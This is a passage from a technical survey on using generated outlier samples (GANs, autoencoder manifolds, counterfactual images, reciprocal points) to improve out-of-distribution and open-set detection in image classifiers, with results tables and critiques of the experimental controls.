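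On EMNIST, ConfGAN produced clear parts of characters, while the original method produced whole characters. ConfGAN detected outliers from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, much better than the original method did, and almost as well as a classifier whose penalty had used FashionMNIST images directly.

Sricharan and Srivastava then trained a VGGNet on CIFAR-10 with β set to 0.1 and tested it on SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN. They report that ConfGAN did better than the original method on every measure and improved AUROC by an average of about 12% across the three test sets. They don't say whether the 12% is in percentage points or a relative increase.

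The evidence comes from a short workshop paper, which shows these results in charts and does not report how much they varied between training runs. The improvement was clearest in AUROC, where Lee and colleagues' published results were oddly low compared with their detection accuracy. If the comparison used similar figures, a 12% gain in AUROC may overstate the practical difference.

ConfGAN also removes the mechanism meant to keep samples near the data. Both of its terms can be high at any distance from the data, as long as the classifier is confident and the discriminator classifies the input as generated. In the two-cluster example, the generator could start at (50, 0), where the logit gap is 200, and leave the outer edge uncovered. Sricharan and Srivastava consider the wider range an advantage because training only on samples close to the edge can leave confident regions farther out.

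However, the objective does not require the generator to cover that wider range. Its samples could all fall in one region where the classifier is wrongly confident, then move to another once the classifier has become unsure there. The classifier might then become confident again in the first region. The character fragments suggest that real training can produce more useful samples than this, but the paper does not measure how varied the samples are or how far they lie from the data.

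## Placing samples with a learned data manifold

In October 2019, Vernekar and colleagues proposed a way to generate boundary samples without a GAN. A separate network learns the shape of the training data, and the method uses the geometry of that shape to place the samples. The classifier then learns to assign these samples to a reject class, an addition the same group had recommended earlier that year.

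The method relies on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, and nearly all combinations of those values look like static. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant and stroke width. Vernekar and colleagues also assume that each class has its own surface, with regions of low density between them.

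On this view, an input can fall outside the data in two ways. It can lie off the surface, as when specks appear in the background of a digit, or it can lie on the surface but have a shape so unusual that few real digits resemble it. Type I samples are meant to cover the first case and type II samples the second.

### Type I samples leave the surface

A conditional variational autoencoder learns the data manifold. The encoder h turns an image and its class label into a short latent code z, and the decoder g turns the code and label back into an image. The code has 8 numbers for MNIST and 10 for FashionMNIST. As the code varies, the decoder's output traces the learned manifold, a surface in the space of all images.

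The Jacobian of the decoder describes this surface near an image x:

$$J(x) = \left.\frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z}\right|_{z = h(x)}$$

For MNIST, J has 784 rows and 8 columns. Each column describes how the pixels change when one number in the code changes slightly, so the columns span the directions tangent to the surface. A direction v is normal to the surface if it is at right angles to every column, or $J^\top v = 0$. The solutions form the left null space of J. A type I sample is a training image plus a short step in a random normal direction:

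$$\tilde{x} = x + s\,v, \qquad J(x)^\top v = 0, \quad \|v\| = 1$$

Vernekar and colleagues choose the step length s at random between 0.1 and 1.

Suppose the inputs are points in a plane and the decoder has a single latent number, with $g(z) = (z, z^2)$. The surface is a parabola. At z = 1, the decoder produces the point (1, 1), and the Jacobian is the column (1, 2), which gives the tangent direction. The direction (2, −1) is normal because 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0. A step of length 0.5 along the normal leads to about (1.45, 0.78), which is 0.5 from the parabola. A step of the same length along the tangent leads to about (1.22, 1.45), which is only about 0.02 from the parabola.

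The step must be short compared with the bends in the surface. From (1, 1), a step of length 2.8 in the opposite normal direction lands on the other arm of the parabola, at (−1.5, 2.25), so the "outlier" would be an ordinary data point.

### The number of normal directions

MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a manifold with 8 tangent directions leaves 776 normal directions at every image. Stepping both ways along each would take 1,552 samples per image, or about 93 million for the 60,000 training images. Vernekar and colleagues describe full coverage as computationally demanding and use random combinations of the normal directions instead. They report that a few samples are enough in practice.

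The manifold's geometry may matter less than it seems. If 776 of the 784 directions in pixel space are normal to the manifold, a random direction is already almost normal, and removing its tangent part takes away only about 1% of its squared length. A type I sample is then close to a training image with faint random noise. If the noise spreads evenly over the image, a step of length 1 changes a typical pixel by 3.6% of its range, and a step of 0.1 changes it by about one grey level out of 256.

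Plain noise of the same strength would therefore be a useful control, but the paper has no results for it. Training images also lie slightly off the learned surface because the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct them perfectly, so a very short step may leave a sample no farther from the surface than some real digits.

### Type II samples stay on the surface

For type II samples, Vernekar and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the latent codes of each class, with mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$. They measure how far a code lies from the mean by its Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in each direction relative to the spread of the codes in that direction. They then find the distance r that encloses 95% of the training data, pick codes evenly from the surface

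$$(z - \hat\mu)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (z - \hat\mu) = r^2$$

and decode them into images.

Suppose a code has two uncorrelated numbers with a mean of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 3. For a Gaussian, r is 2.45, so the surface is an ellipse that extends 2.45 from the centre along the first axis and 7.3 along the second. With eight numbers, r is 3.94, and half of all codes lie within 2.71 of the centre.

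About 5% of training images lie beyond this surface. In a class of 6,000 digits, about 300 images therefore keep their ordinary label even though the samples just inside them belong to the reject class. This may do little harm to FPR95, which is measured at a threshold where the detector also rejects 5% of familiar inputs.

A single Gaussian can miss gaps within a class. For example, sevens written with and without a crossbar may form two clusters of codes, and the ellipsoid would surround both without placing any samples in the sparse region between them. A code at the edge of the fours might also decode into a good nine. Vernekar and colleagues cite their detection results as evidence for the Gaussian assumption but report no results for type II samples alone.

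Both recipes have an advantage over a GAN because their samples don't depend on a generator covering every side of the data. In the three-dimensional example where GAN samples missed much of the edge, the type II samples surrounded the data.

### Results on digits and clothing

The table gives FPR95 for the maximum softmax score after ordinary training, for joint training with a GAN and for the manifold method.

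| Training data | Test outliers | Ordinary | GAN | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 13.1% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 84.5% | 87.4% | 4.1% |
| FashionMNIST | EMNIST letters | 88.1% | 87.3% | 6.4% |
| FashionMNIST | Points on a large sphere | 97.2% | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| MNIST digits 0–4 | MNIST digits 5–9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |
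| MNIST digits 0–4 | EMNIST letters | 25.3% | 22.1% | 3.7% |
| Five FashionMNIST classes | The other five classes | 73.5% | 55.8% | 19.7% |

On the full datasets, the manifold method removed most of the errors that remained after ordinary training. Classification accuracy fell slightly, from 99.0% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 91.9% to 91.2% on FashionMNIST.

The results on held-out digits are much less encouraging. A classifier trained on the digits 0 to 4 accepted 23.0% of the other digits, more than after ordinary training, but only 3.7% of letters. Letters had been harder than digits for the ordinary classifier to reject. The order may have reversed because the held-out digits went through the same scanning and cropping as the training digits, while the letters came from a separately prepared dataset. Type I samples train the classifier to detect faint changes in pixel values, so it may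 recognise images from another dataset by their texture instead of their shapes.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the held-out clothing classes also came from the same dataset as the training classes, and detection there improved greatly. The ODIN detector achieved part of that improvement without generated samples. Its FPR95 on held-out clothing was 29.2%, and its AUROC of 92.1% was almost the same as the manifold method's 92.5%.

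Vernekar and colleagues tuned the method with NotMNIST as the outliers for MNIST, and with EMNIST as the outliers for FashionMNIST. The 1.6% and 4.1% in the table therefore come from outliers not used in tuning, although MNIST digits look a lot like EMNIST characters. Each published figure is the better result from two scores, the probability of the reject class and the largest probability of a known class. The reject class gave the better result in every experiment except those with digits 0 to 4.

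The manifold method differs from the GAN method in its samples and also replaces the uniform target with a reject class. The improvement on the large sphere could come mainly from the reject class, which has a better chance of remaining the top prediction far from the data. In this comparison, Vernekar and colleagues did not train a reject class on GAN samples or a uniform target on manifold samples, either of which would help separate the two effects.

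All of this evidence comes from small greyscale images. The 2019 paper leaves CIFAR and ImageNet to future work. *Training Reject-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection via Explicit Boundary Sample Generation* (Vernekar, 2020) again compares the approach with other detectors on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

### Learning how far to step

Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models*, combine an autoencoder with adversarial training. They encode each training image and add random noise ε to its code. A network G sets the size of the noise, and the decoder g turns the result into an image. G maximises

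$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log D'(z + \epsilon) + \log\bigl(1 - D(g(z + \epsilon))\bigr)\bigr], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, G(z))$$

The discriminator D′ is trained to distinguish perturbed codes from real ones, and D is trained to distinguish decoded images from training images. G is therefore trained to produce codes that resemble real codes but decode into images that D can classify as generated. Each sample starts from a different training image, which should reduce mode collapse.

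However, this objective has an unhelpful solution. Variational autoencoders tend to produce slightly blurry images, so a good discriminator may recognise a decoded image even when G adds no noise. Without noise, the codes are also indistinguishable from real ones, so both terms would reach their best possible values and the "outliers" would be blurry copies of the training data. Sensoy and colleagues show examples of distorted digits, so training evidently doesn't always reach this solution.

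Their classifier computes one number $f_k$ per class, an estimate of the logarithm of that class's density relative to the outliers' density. It converts these numbers into probabilities by

$$p_k = \frac{1 + e^{f_k}}{K + \sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The prediction approaches uniform when all the $f_k$ are very negative, even if they differ. With two classes and values of −5 and −10, the first class gets a probability of 50.2%, while a softmax would give it 99.3%.

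Sensoy and colleagues trained on five classes and tested on the other five. Their method's AUROC was 96.5% on MNIST, compared with 96.6% for joint training with a GAN, and 77.5% on CIFAR-10, the highest among the methods they compared. The CIFAR-10 result is evidence from colour images, though on a small scale.

### A test on larger colour datasets

Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022), in *UQGAN*, compared their own method with their reimplementations of joint training and the method of Sensoy and colleagues. UQGAN trains a GAN on the latent codes of an autoencoder and generates separate outliers for each class. Training rewards the generator for codes that look real for a class but decode into images that the classifier places outside that class. An outlier for one class may therefore be an ordinary member of another.

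UQGAN has an optional term that spreads the generated codes over different directions so that they surround each class. It measures angles from real codes, rather than from the origin as the pull-away term of Lee and colleagues did, so it penalises samples that all lie on one side of the data. Oberdiek and colleagues found it useful in low-dimensional latent spaces, but set its weight to zero in most of their parameter studies on CIFAR-10, where codes had 128 dimensions.

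They trained a small residual network on five CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives FPR95.

| Test outliers | Ordinary softmax | Joint training with a GAN | Learned latent steps | UQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other five CIFAR-10 classes | 90.7% | 88.5% | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| LSUN scenes | 87.1% | 81.7% | 83.2% | 80.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 88.5% | 87.5% | 89.4% | 81.1% |
| MNIST | 83.1% | 83.2% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
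| SVHN house numbers | 88.8% | 85.5% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| All outliers together | 87.7% | 85.0% | 45.4% | 45.8% |

The pooled results on colour images give the most weight to SVHN, which has the largest test set and supplies about 43% of the outliers. They seem to show that both latent-space methods work, but if all five sets counted equally, the averages would be 62.5% for learned latent steps and 62.7% for UQGAN. On photographs of scenes and of unfamiliar objects, neither method did much better than joint training, which improved only modestly on the plain softmax score.

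Oberdiek and colleagues also trained a classifier on real outliers from the test datasets to estimate how much improvement was possible. With a penalty for confident predictions, it had an FPR95 of 81.4% on the held-out CIFAR-10 classes, so no method had much room to improve there. But on LSUN it reached 7.9%, far below UQGAN's 80.5%. Evidently, UQGAN's classifier could have learned much more about scenes than it did from the generated samples.

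The same pattern is stronger on CIFAR-100. After training on 50 of its classes, UQGAN lowered FPR95 from 89.7% to 12.0% on house numbers, but only from 90.9% to 89.6% on the other 50 classes. On scenes and clothing, FPR95 rose slightly.

The largest test used 100 classes of TinyImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. FPR95 over all outliers was 92.5% for the softmax score and 47.2% for UQGAN. It fell to 13.7% when Oberdiek and colleagues combined UQGAN with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. Dropout without generated samples gave 95.9%, so the samples helped. But digits and clothing make up about nine tenths of these outliers, so a detector could reach 13.7% while accepting nearly every photograph of an unfamiliar object.

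Blur might account for some of these results. In both latent-space methods, all the outliers come from a decoder but the training images do not, so a classifier can learn to treat missing detail as a sign of an outlier. That could help it detect SVHN images, whose house numbers are often blurry. FashionMNIST images also have little fine detail, but their detection improved much less, so blur is at best a partial explanation. Training with unperturbed reconstructions as the outliers would test this explanation.

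The MNIST results are another reason to suspect such cues. In the same study, learned latent steps lowered FPR95 on EMNIST letters from 29.3% to 3.6% but raised it on held-out digits from 22.2% to 40.5%. Vernekar and colleagues had found a similar contrast with a different generator.

*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) still describes constructing a suitable outlier set for real tasks as an open problem. In its experiments with real training outliers, the results depended critically on which outliers the classifier received.

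### Using an explicit density

*Boundary of Distribution Support Generator (BDSG)* first trains an invertible network that computes a density $p_g$, then trains a second generator B to find the edge of that density. For each sample in a batch of N, B minimises

$$p_g(B(z_i)) + \lambda_1 \min_j \|B(z_i) - x_j\| + \frac{\lambda_2}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\|z_i - z_j\|}{\|B(z_i) - B(z_j)\|}$$

The first term moves samples out of dense regions. The second pulls them towards the nearest training input, and the third is large when different codes produce nearly the same output. The density model stays fixed, so B has a stationary target, unlike the generator in joint training.

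The paper also measures where its samples fall in a plane with two clusters of points, where 80% of the generated samples had a true density within a chosen low range. Without the third term, the generator underwent mode collapse. On MNIST, the average distance from a sample to the nearest training image was 0.8, while the smallest distance between two digit classes was about 10.

*OMASGAN* replaces the density with a statistical divergence that a discriminator can estimate, so it doesn't need an invertible network. It then retrains a generator of normal data to avoid the boundary samples and trains a detector to recognise them. It reports an average AUROC gain over earlier anomaly detectors of at least 24 percentage points on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10.

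Both methods thus have results on colour images, but for a different task. In their main experiments, one class of a dataset counts as anomalous and the others together as normal. Neither method trains a classifier to tell the normal classes apart, so the results don't show whether the samples would improve a classifier's confidence.

Other researchers have applied the idea of type II samples in a classifier's own feature space. VOS fits a Gaussian to the features of each known class and samples outliers where the likelihood is low, as Wevolver's *virtual outlier synthesis framework for improving out of distribution detection performance* explains for object detection. VOS needs no decoder, so blur can't reveal which samples are synthetic. However, it was only modestly better than the plain softmax score in the CIFAR-100 comparison by Liao and colleagues.

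## Counterfactual images and generated unknown classes

Vernekar and colleagues place their samples by geometry, without using the classifier's predictions. *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018) uses the classifier to generate images for open-set recognition. The method starts from the latent code of a real image and changes that code until the classifier gives the decoded image a low score for every known class.

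The name "counterfactual image" refers to the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactual statements. On his account, a claim about what kangaroos would do without tails is about whichever situation with tailless kangaroos is most like the real one. Likewise, the counterfactual of a handwritten 3 is the image most similar to it that belongs to no known class.

### Searching from a real image

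Three networks first learn to represent the training images: an encoder E, a generator G that decodes the latent codes, and a discriminator D. D minimises the first of these losses, while E and G minimise the second:

$$L_D = \sum_x \bigl[D(G(E(x))) - D(x)\bigr] + P(D)$$

$$L_G = \sum_x \bigl[\|x - G(E(x))\|_1 - D(G(E(x)))\bigr]$$

This discriminator is a Wasserstein critic, which outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. Training raises the score on real images and lowers it on reconstructed ones. The penalty P(D) keeps the size of the score's gradient close to 1 between the two sets, so the generator can still learn from it even when the critic separates the sets completely. The first term of $L_G$, the reconstruction error, discourages mode collapse because the generator has to reproduce every training image.

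Neal and colleagues also train an ordinary classifier with K classes. They then pick a training image x at random, encode it, and run a fixed number of gradient descent steps on the code z to minimise

$$\|z - E(x)\|^2 + \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{c_i}\Bigr)$$

Here $c_i$ is the classifier's logit for class i on the decoded image G(z). The first term keeps the code close to where it started. The second is the negative log-probability of an extra "unknown" class whose logit is always zero:

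$$-\log \frac{e^0}{e^0 + \sum_i e^{c_i}} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_i e^{c_i}\Bigr)$$

Suppose there are three known classes and the starting image has logits of 4, 1 and −1. The second term is log(1 + 54.6 + 2.7 + 0.4), or 4.07, so the unknown class has a probability of 1.7%. If the search reaches an image with logits of −2, −3 and −3, the term falls to 0.21 and the probability rises to 81%. This decrease of 3.86 lowers the objective as long as the new code is less than about 1.96 from the old one.

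Neal and colleagues generate 6,400 images this way, label them all as class K+1, and add them to the training data. A new classifier starts from the weights of the old one and learns all K+1 classes, with the logit of the unknown class still fixed at zero. To detect unknown inputs, they subtract the largest known-class probability from the probability of the unknown class.

This score again mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity. Suppose a classifier assigns two images a 20% probability for the unknown class. The first image has the remaining 80% on a single known class and scores −0.6. The second has it split evenly between two known classes, so it scores −0.2 and ranks as less familiar.

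### Low logits instead of equal ones

The uniformity penalty of Lee and colleagues is zero whenever all logits are equal, whatever their value. With three logits of 4, the prediction is uniform, but the second term of the counterfactual objective is 5.10, higher than for the confident starting image above. The search therefore has to lower all the logits to minimize this term, and cannot do so just by finding an image that fits several known classes equally well.

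However, ordinary training does not fix the level of the logits, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them. Subtracting 6 from each of the starting logits gives −2, −5 and −7. The three-class prediction is still 95% confident in the first class, but the extra class now has a probability of 87%. With this classifier, the search would hardly need to move, so an ordinary training image would become an example of the unknown class. Whether zero is a sensible dividing line therefore depends on the level at which training leaves the known-class logits.

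Unlike in joint training, the networks stay fixed during the search, so the generator and classifier cannot oscillate in response to each other's updates. Each outlier starts from its own image, so the outliers are unlikely to all end up in the same place. The distance term directly penalises codes far from the real image, whereas Lee and colleagues relied on the discriminator to keep samples close to the data.

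However, the search cannot respond to what the new classifier learns. It follows the first classifier's mistakes, so a genuine digit in unusual handwriting may have low logits and be labeled "unknown". Like the generator in joint training, it also avoids out-of-distribution inputs on which the classifier is wrongly confident. The GAN losses include only the codes of training images, so they do not require images decoded from other codes to look realistic.

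### Results on held-out classes

Neal and colleagues trained on six randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-10, SVHN or MNIST and treated the other four as unknown. In two other tests, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, they used four non-animal classes from CIFAR-10 as known and 10 or 50 animal classes from CIFAR-100 as unknown. For TinyImageNet, they used 20 known and 180 unknown classes. The table gives AUROC averaged over five class splits, with the standard deviation in brackets where they report it.

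| Dataset | Softmax score | Blended images | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% (0.6) | 98.4% (0.5) | 98.8% (0.4) |
| SVHN | 88.6% (1.4) | 89.6% (1.7) | 91.0% (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% (3.8) | 67.5% (4.4) | 69.9% (3.8) |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5% | 81.9% | 82.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7% | 58.0% | 58.6% |

The middle column is a useful control, a variant of Generative OpenMax that uses the same encoder, generator and number of synthetic images as the counterfactual search but makes those images by blending the codes of two training images. The counterfactual search did better on every dataset, which suggests that the choice of samples matters. But the variant also uses a different detection score, so the samples may not account for the whole difference.

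The improvement over the softmax score is small. On CIFAR-10, it is 2.2 points, against a standard deviation of 3.8. That deviation includes differences in difficulty between class splits, so the improvement could still hold in every split, but the paper does not report per-split results.

The second classifier also started from the trained weights of the first, so it had more training in total. Its accuracy on the known CIFAR-10 classes was 82.1%, compared with 80.1% for the first classifier. The extra training could therefore explain part of the better detection. A fair control would continue training the first classifier for equally long without the counterfactual images.

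A later comparison by Kong and Ramanan does not clearly contradict the small improvement, although it lists a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 for softmax (75.7%) than for counterfactual images (69.9%). They took the second number from earlier papers but describe training their own classifiers on five random splits, and nothing shows that these splits match those of Neal and colleagues.

The source of the 75.7% is also unclear. Kong and Ramanan report the same numbers as Neal and colleagues for both the softmax score and OpenMax on SVHN and TinyImageNet, but much higher numbers for both on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 numbers therefore probably come from a different experiment, so the comparison doesn't show that counterfactual images make detection worse.

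### A teacher, an explorer and a student

Later methods returned to training a generator jointly with the classifier. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (Jang and Kim, 2021) uses an ordinary classifier as the teacher, a GAN as the explorer, and another classifier as the student, which detects unknown classes.

The teacher first softens the labels of the training images. Let s be its probability for the correct class, after dividing the logits by a temperature. For a correctly classified image, the student's target for that class is

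$$q = 0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum run over all correctly classified training images. The remaining 1 − q goes to an unknown class. An image halfway along the range has a target of 0.85 for its label and 0.15 for "unknown". Images that the teacher misclassifies get 0.7 and 0.3. Unlike label smoothing, this gives the student different targets for typical and doubtful images.

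The explorer's generator minimises log(1 − D) plus a penalty that is low when the student labels the sample as unknown. Lee and colleagues use a similar generator loss, but with a uniform target instead of an unknown class. The generator sometimes copies known classes, so Jang and Kim train the student only on samples for which its output for every known class is below 0.3.

The filter protects ordinary images from the wrong label, but it also discards any strange input that the student is confident about, so the student never learns from that mistake. In a test with four classes of points in a plane, every generated sample in the early rounds had very high confidence for a known class. The first samples passed the filter after 19 epochs. They lay between the classes, and their positions kept changing in later epochs. Jang and Kim admit that some may overlap with the known classes, but argue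 that the samples soon move elsewhere and the student then relearns the area.

They also tested the components separately, using the macro-averaged F1 score, which combines missed images and false assignments for each class and averages over the classes. With MNIST digits as known classes and EMNIST letters as unknown ones, adding the teacher helped but adding only the explorer did not. With CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the explorer alone had almost no effect or made the results worse. The teacher and the explorer together did better than either alone.

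This is likely because a student without the teacher's hints gives the generator no useful signal about what counts as "unknown". Lee and colleagues' joint training has the same difficulty at the start.

On CIFAR-10, the full method reached an AUROC of 90.5%, compared with a published 69.9% for counterfactual images, but the student's architecture alone, without a teacher or generated samples, reached 90.3%. This architecture gives each class a separate small network that can reject an input independently of the others. Adding the teacher and explorer together helped more on CIFAR+10, where AUROC rose from 90.7% to 95.1%, but added only 0.3 points on TinyImageNet.

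### Reciprocal points and confusing samples

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, start with a different kind of classifier. For each class k, it learns a reciprocal point $P^k$ in feature space, which represents everything that is not k. The farther an image's features lie from that point, the more likely the class:

$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{e^{d(x, P^k)}}{\sum_i e^{d(x, P^i)}}$$

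Another loss term limits how far each class may lie from its own reciprocal point. Training pushes the known classes towards the edge of a bounded region, and unfamiliar inputs should stay nearer the middle. The detector scores each input by its largest distance to any reciprocal point, with higher scores counting as more familiar.

Chen and colleagues then train a GAN together with this classifier to produce what they call confusing samples. Write $S_k$ for the softmax of a sample's distances to the N reciprocal points. The generator maximises

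$$\log D(G(z)) + \beta H, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k \log S_k$$

and the classifier also tries to raise H on the generated samples. This is close to the joint training of Lee and colleagues, with distances in place of logits and entropy in place of the forward KL divergence. Chen and colleagues expect a sample with high entropy to lie near all the reciprocal points. But the entropy only requires equal distances. Distances of 1, 1 and 1 give the same entropy as 9, 9 and 9, although the detector could accept the second sample as familiar.

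As printed, the entropy term is also weak. With six classes and the paper's β of 0.1, going from complete certainty to a uniform prediction changes the objective by only 0.03. The generator can therefore improve the objective much more by imitating the training data.

Two additions make the samples usable. Chen and colleagues keep separate batch normalisation statistics for generated images. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal features by their average and spread within a batch, so the separate statistics keep generated images from distorting the features of real ones. After each round, they also give the classifier an extra update on real images only, which they call focus training. The table shows the effect of each addition on a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10.

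| Method | TNR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | TNR95, SVHN | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.9% | 86.3% | 32.1% | 90.6% |
| Joint confidence loss | 35.8% | 87.8% | 34.7% | 92.2% |
| Reciprocal points | 47.0% | 89.7% | 53.8% | 93.2% |
| With confusing samples, shared batch statistics | 46.3% | 88.8% | 44.7% | 90.9% |
| With confusing samples, no focus training | 46.7% | 89.7% | 71.0% | 95.6% |
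| With confusing samples, both additions | 48.5% | 90.3% | 79.1% | 96.6% |

The confusing samples raised TNR95 for detecting house numbers from 53.8% to 79.1%. On CIFAR-100, whose images resemble the training data much more, the rise was only 1.5 points. With shared batch statistics, the samples made detection worse on both sets. Part of the final improvement may come from focus training doubling the number of updates on real images. Testing reciprocal points with the extra updates but no generated samples would show how much.

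The second row reports a rare test of Lee and colleagues' method on a better classifier than their VGGNet. The method still helped, but it raised TNR95 on house numbers by only 2.6 points, compared with 11.7 in the original experiment. The AUROCs in this study are higher than the detection accuracies, as one would expect, so the AUROC improvements of 1.5 and 1.6 points are easier to trust than the much larger ones from 2018. However, Chen and colleagues were comparing the method with their own, and they do not say how they tuned it.

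On the open-set benchmarks of Neal and colleagues, the confusing samples raised the AUROC of the reciprocal-point classifier by 0.1 points on MNIST, 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on TinyImageNet. The classifier already had most of its advantage over older methods without these samples.

### A better-trained ordinary classifier

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether a well-trained ordinary classifier could match these methods. They found that the published softmax results, which later papers copied, came from networks trained for only 30 epochs. Chen and colleagues add that the original baseline used a hinge loss that is hard to optimise, although Neal and colleagues describe cross-entropy in their paper.

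Training for 100 epochs alone raised the softmax AUROC on TinyImageNet from 57.7% to 68.9%. Vaze and colleagues then trained for longer, with a better learning-rate schedule and stronger random distortions of the training images, and replaced the maximum softmax score with the maximum logit. These changes brought accuracy on the known classes to 82.5% and AUROC to 78.2%. Gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training and adding label smoothing brought them to 84.2% and 83.0%. Smoothing did not help on the other datasets. Vaze and colleagues chose these settings by accuracy on the known classes, so the tuning needed no outliers.

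For a fairer comparison, they retrained the competing methods with similar improvements. The table gives the resulting AUROCs.

| Dataset | Softmax score | Counterfactual images | Maximum logit | Reciprocal points with confusing samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | 96.0% | 89.9% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 87.2% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR+10 | 95.6% | 91.1% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
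| CIFAR+50 | 94.0% | 90.3% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 82.7% | 62.6% | 83.0% | 82.5% |

Better training raised the softmax score on CIFAR-10 by 22.4 points, about ten times the improvement that Neal and colleagues had reported for counterfactual images. The retrained classifier with counterfactual images now scores below plain softmax on all six benchmarks, and on SVHN it did slightly worse than in the original paper. Vaze and colleagues improved only the last stage of the counterfactual method, the training of the classifier with K+1 classes, and left the GAN unchanged. A better generator might therefore narrow the gap, but the original GAN's images seem to make a good classifier worse.

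Confusing samples did better. Averaged over the six benchmarks, reciprocal points with these samples performed almost exactly as well as the maximum logit of an ordinary classifier. On TinyImageNet, they took 7.5 hours to train per class split, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary classifier.

The maximum logit works because it keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Logits of 8, 2 and 2 give the same probabilities as 3, −3 and −3, but their maximum logits are 8 and 3. Vaze and colleagues found that during training, feature magnitudes grow much more for images from known classes than for images from unknown classes. This gives some support to the counterfactual objective, which also treats low logits as a sign of an unknown class, although ordinary training does not guarantee that images from unknown classes will have low logits.

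Across datasets and three training methods, accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95. Some of this must reflect the datasets, since MNIST is easy and TinyImageNet hard on both measures, so comparisons within one dataset are more convincing. The correlation was 0.93 among the training recipes on TinyImageNet and at least 0.99 among residual networks of different sizes on ImageNet. Across architectures on ImageNet, it fell to 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were not.

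Vaze and colleagues also built harder benchmarks, in which the unknown classes are, for example, bird species that share many features with the known species. The maximum logit did better than reciprocal points on the bird and aircraft benchmarks, and slightly worse on the ImageNet one. They could not test confusing samples on the larger images in these benchmarks because the training needed too much computing power.

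### Recent uses of generated unknowns

*Beyond the Known* (2024) deals with a classifier that must adapt to a new kind of image while new classes appear. It pauses the classifier's training halfway, trains a GAN on examples treated as negatives, and then resumes training with the generated images. The generator must also produce images that the classifier assigns to a known class, so the method, like ConfGAN, targets confident mistakes.

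*BackMix* (2025) argues that open-set methods focus on modelling known classes or the space of unknown classes and overlook image backgrounds. A classifier that recognises ships partly by the water around them could mistake an unfamiliar object at sea for a ship. Training on generated unknowns that keep the water would not necessarily correct this.

GANs are also still used on sensor data. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) uses a GAN in a two-stage method related to OpenMax, which identifies drones by their radio signals and assigns all unfamiliar types to one extra class. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) criticises earlier GAN methods for using a single reject category. Its generator takes continuous physical parameters as input, which is meant to make drones of different mechanical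 design form separate clusters even if none of them appeared in training. These parameters define a range of plausible unknowns for the generator to cover. Such a range is much harder to specify for photographs of arbitrary objects.
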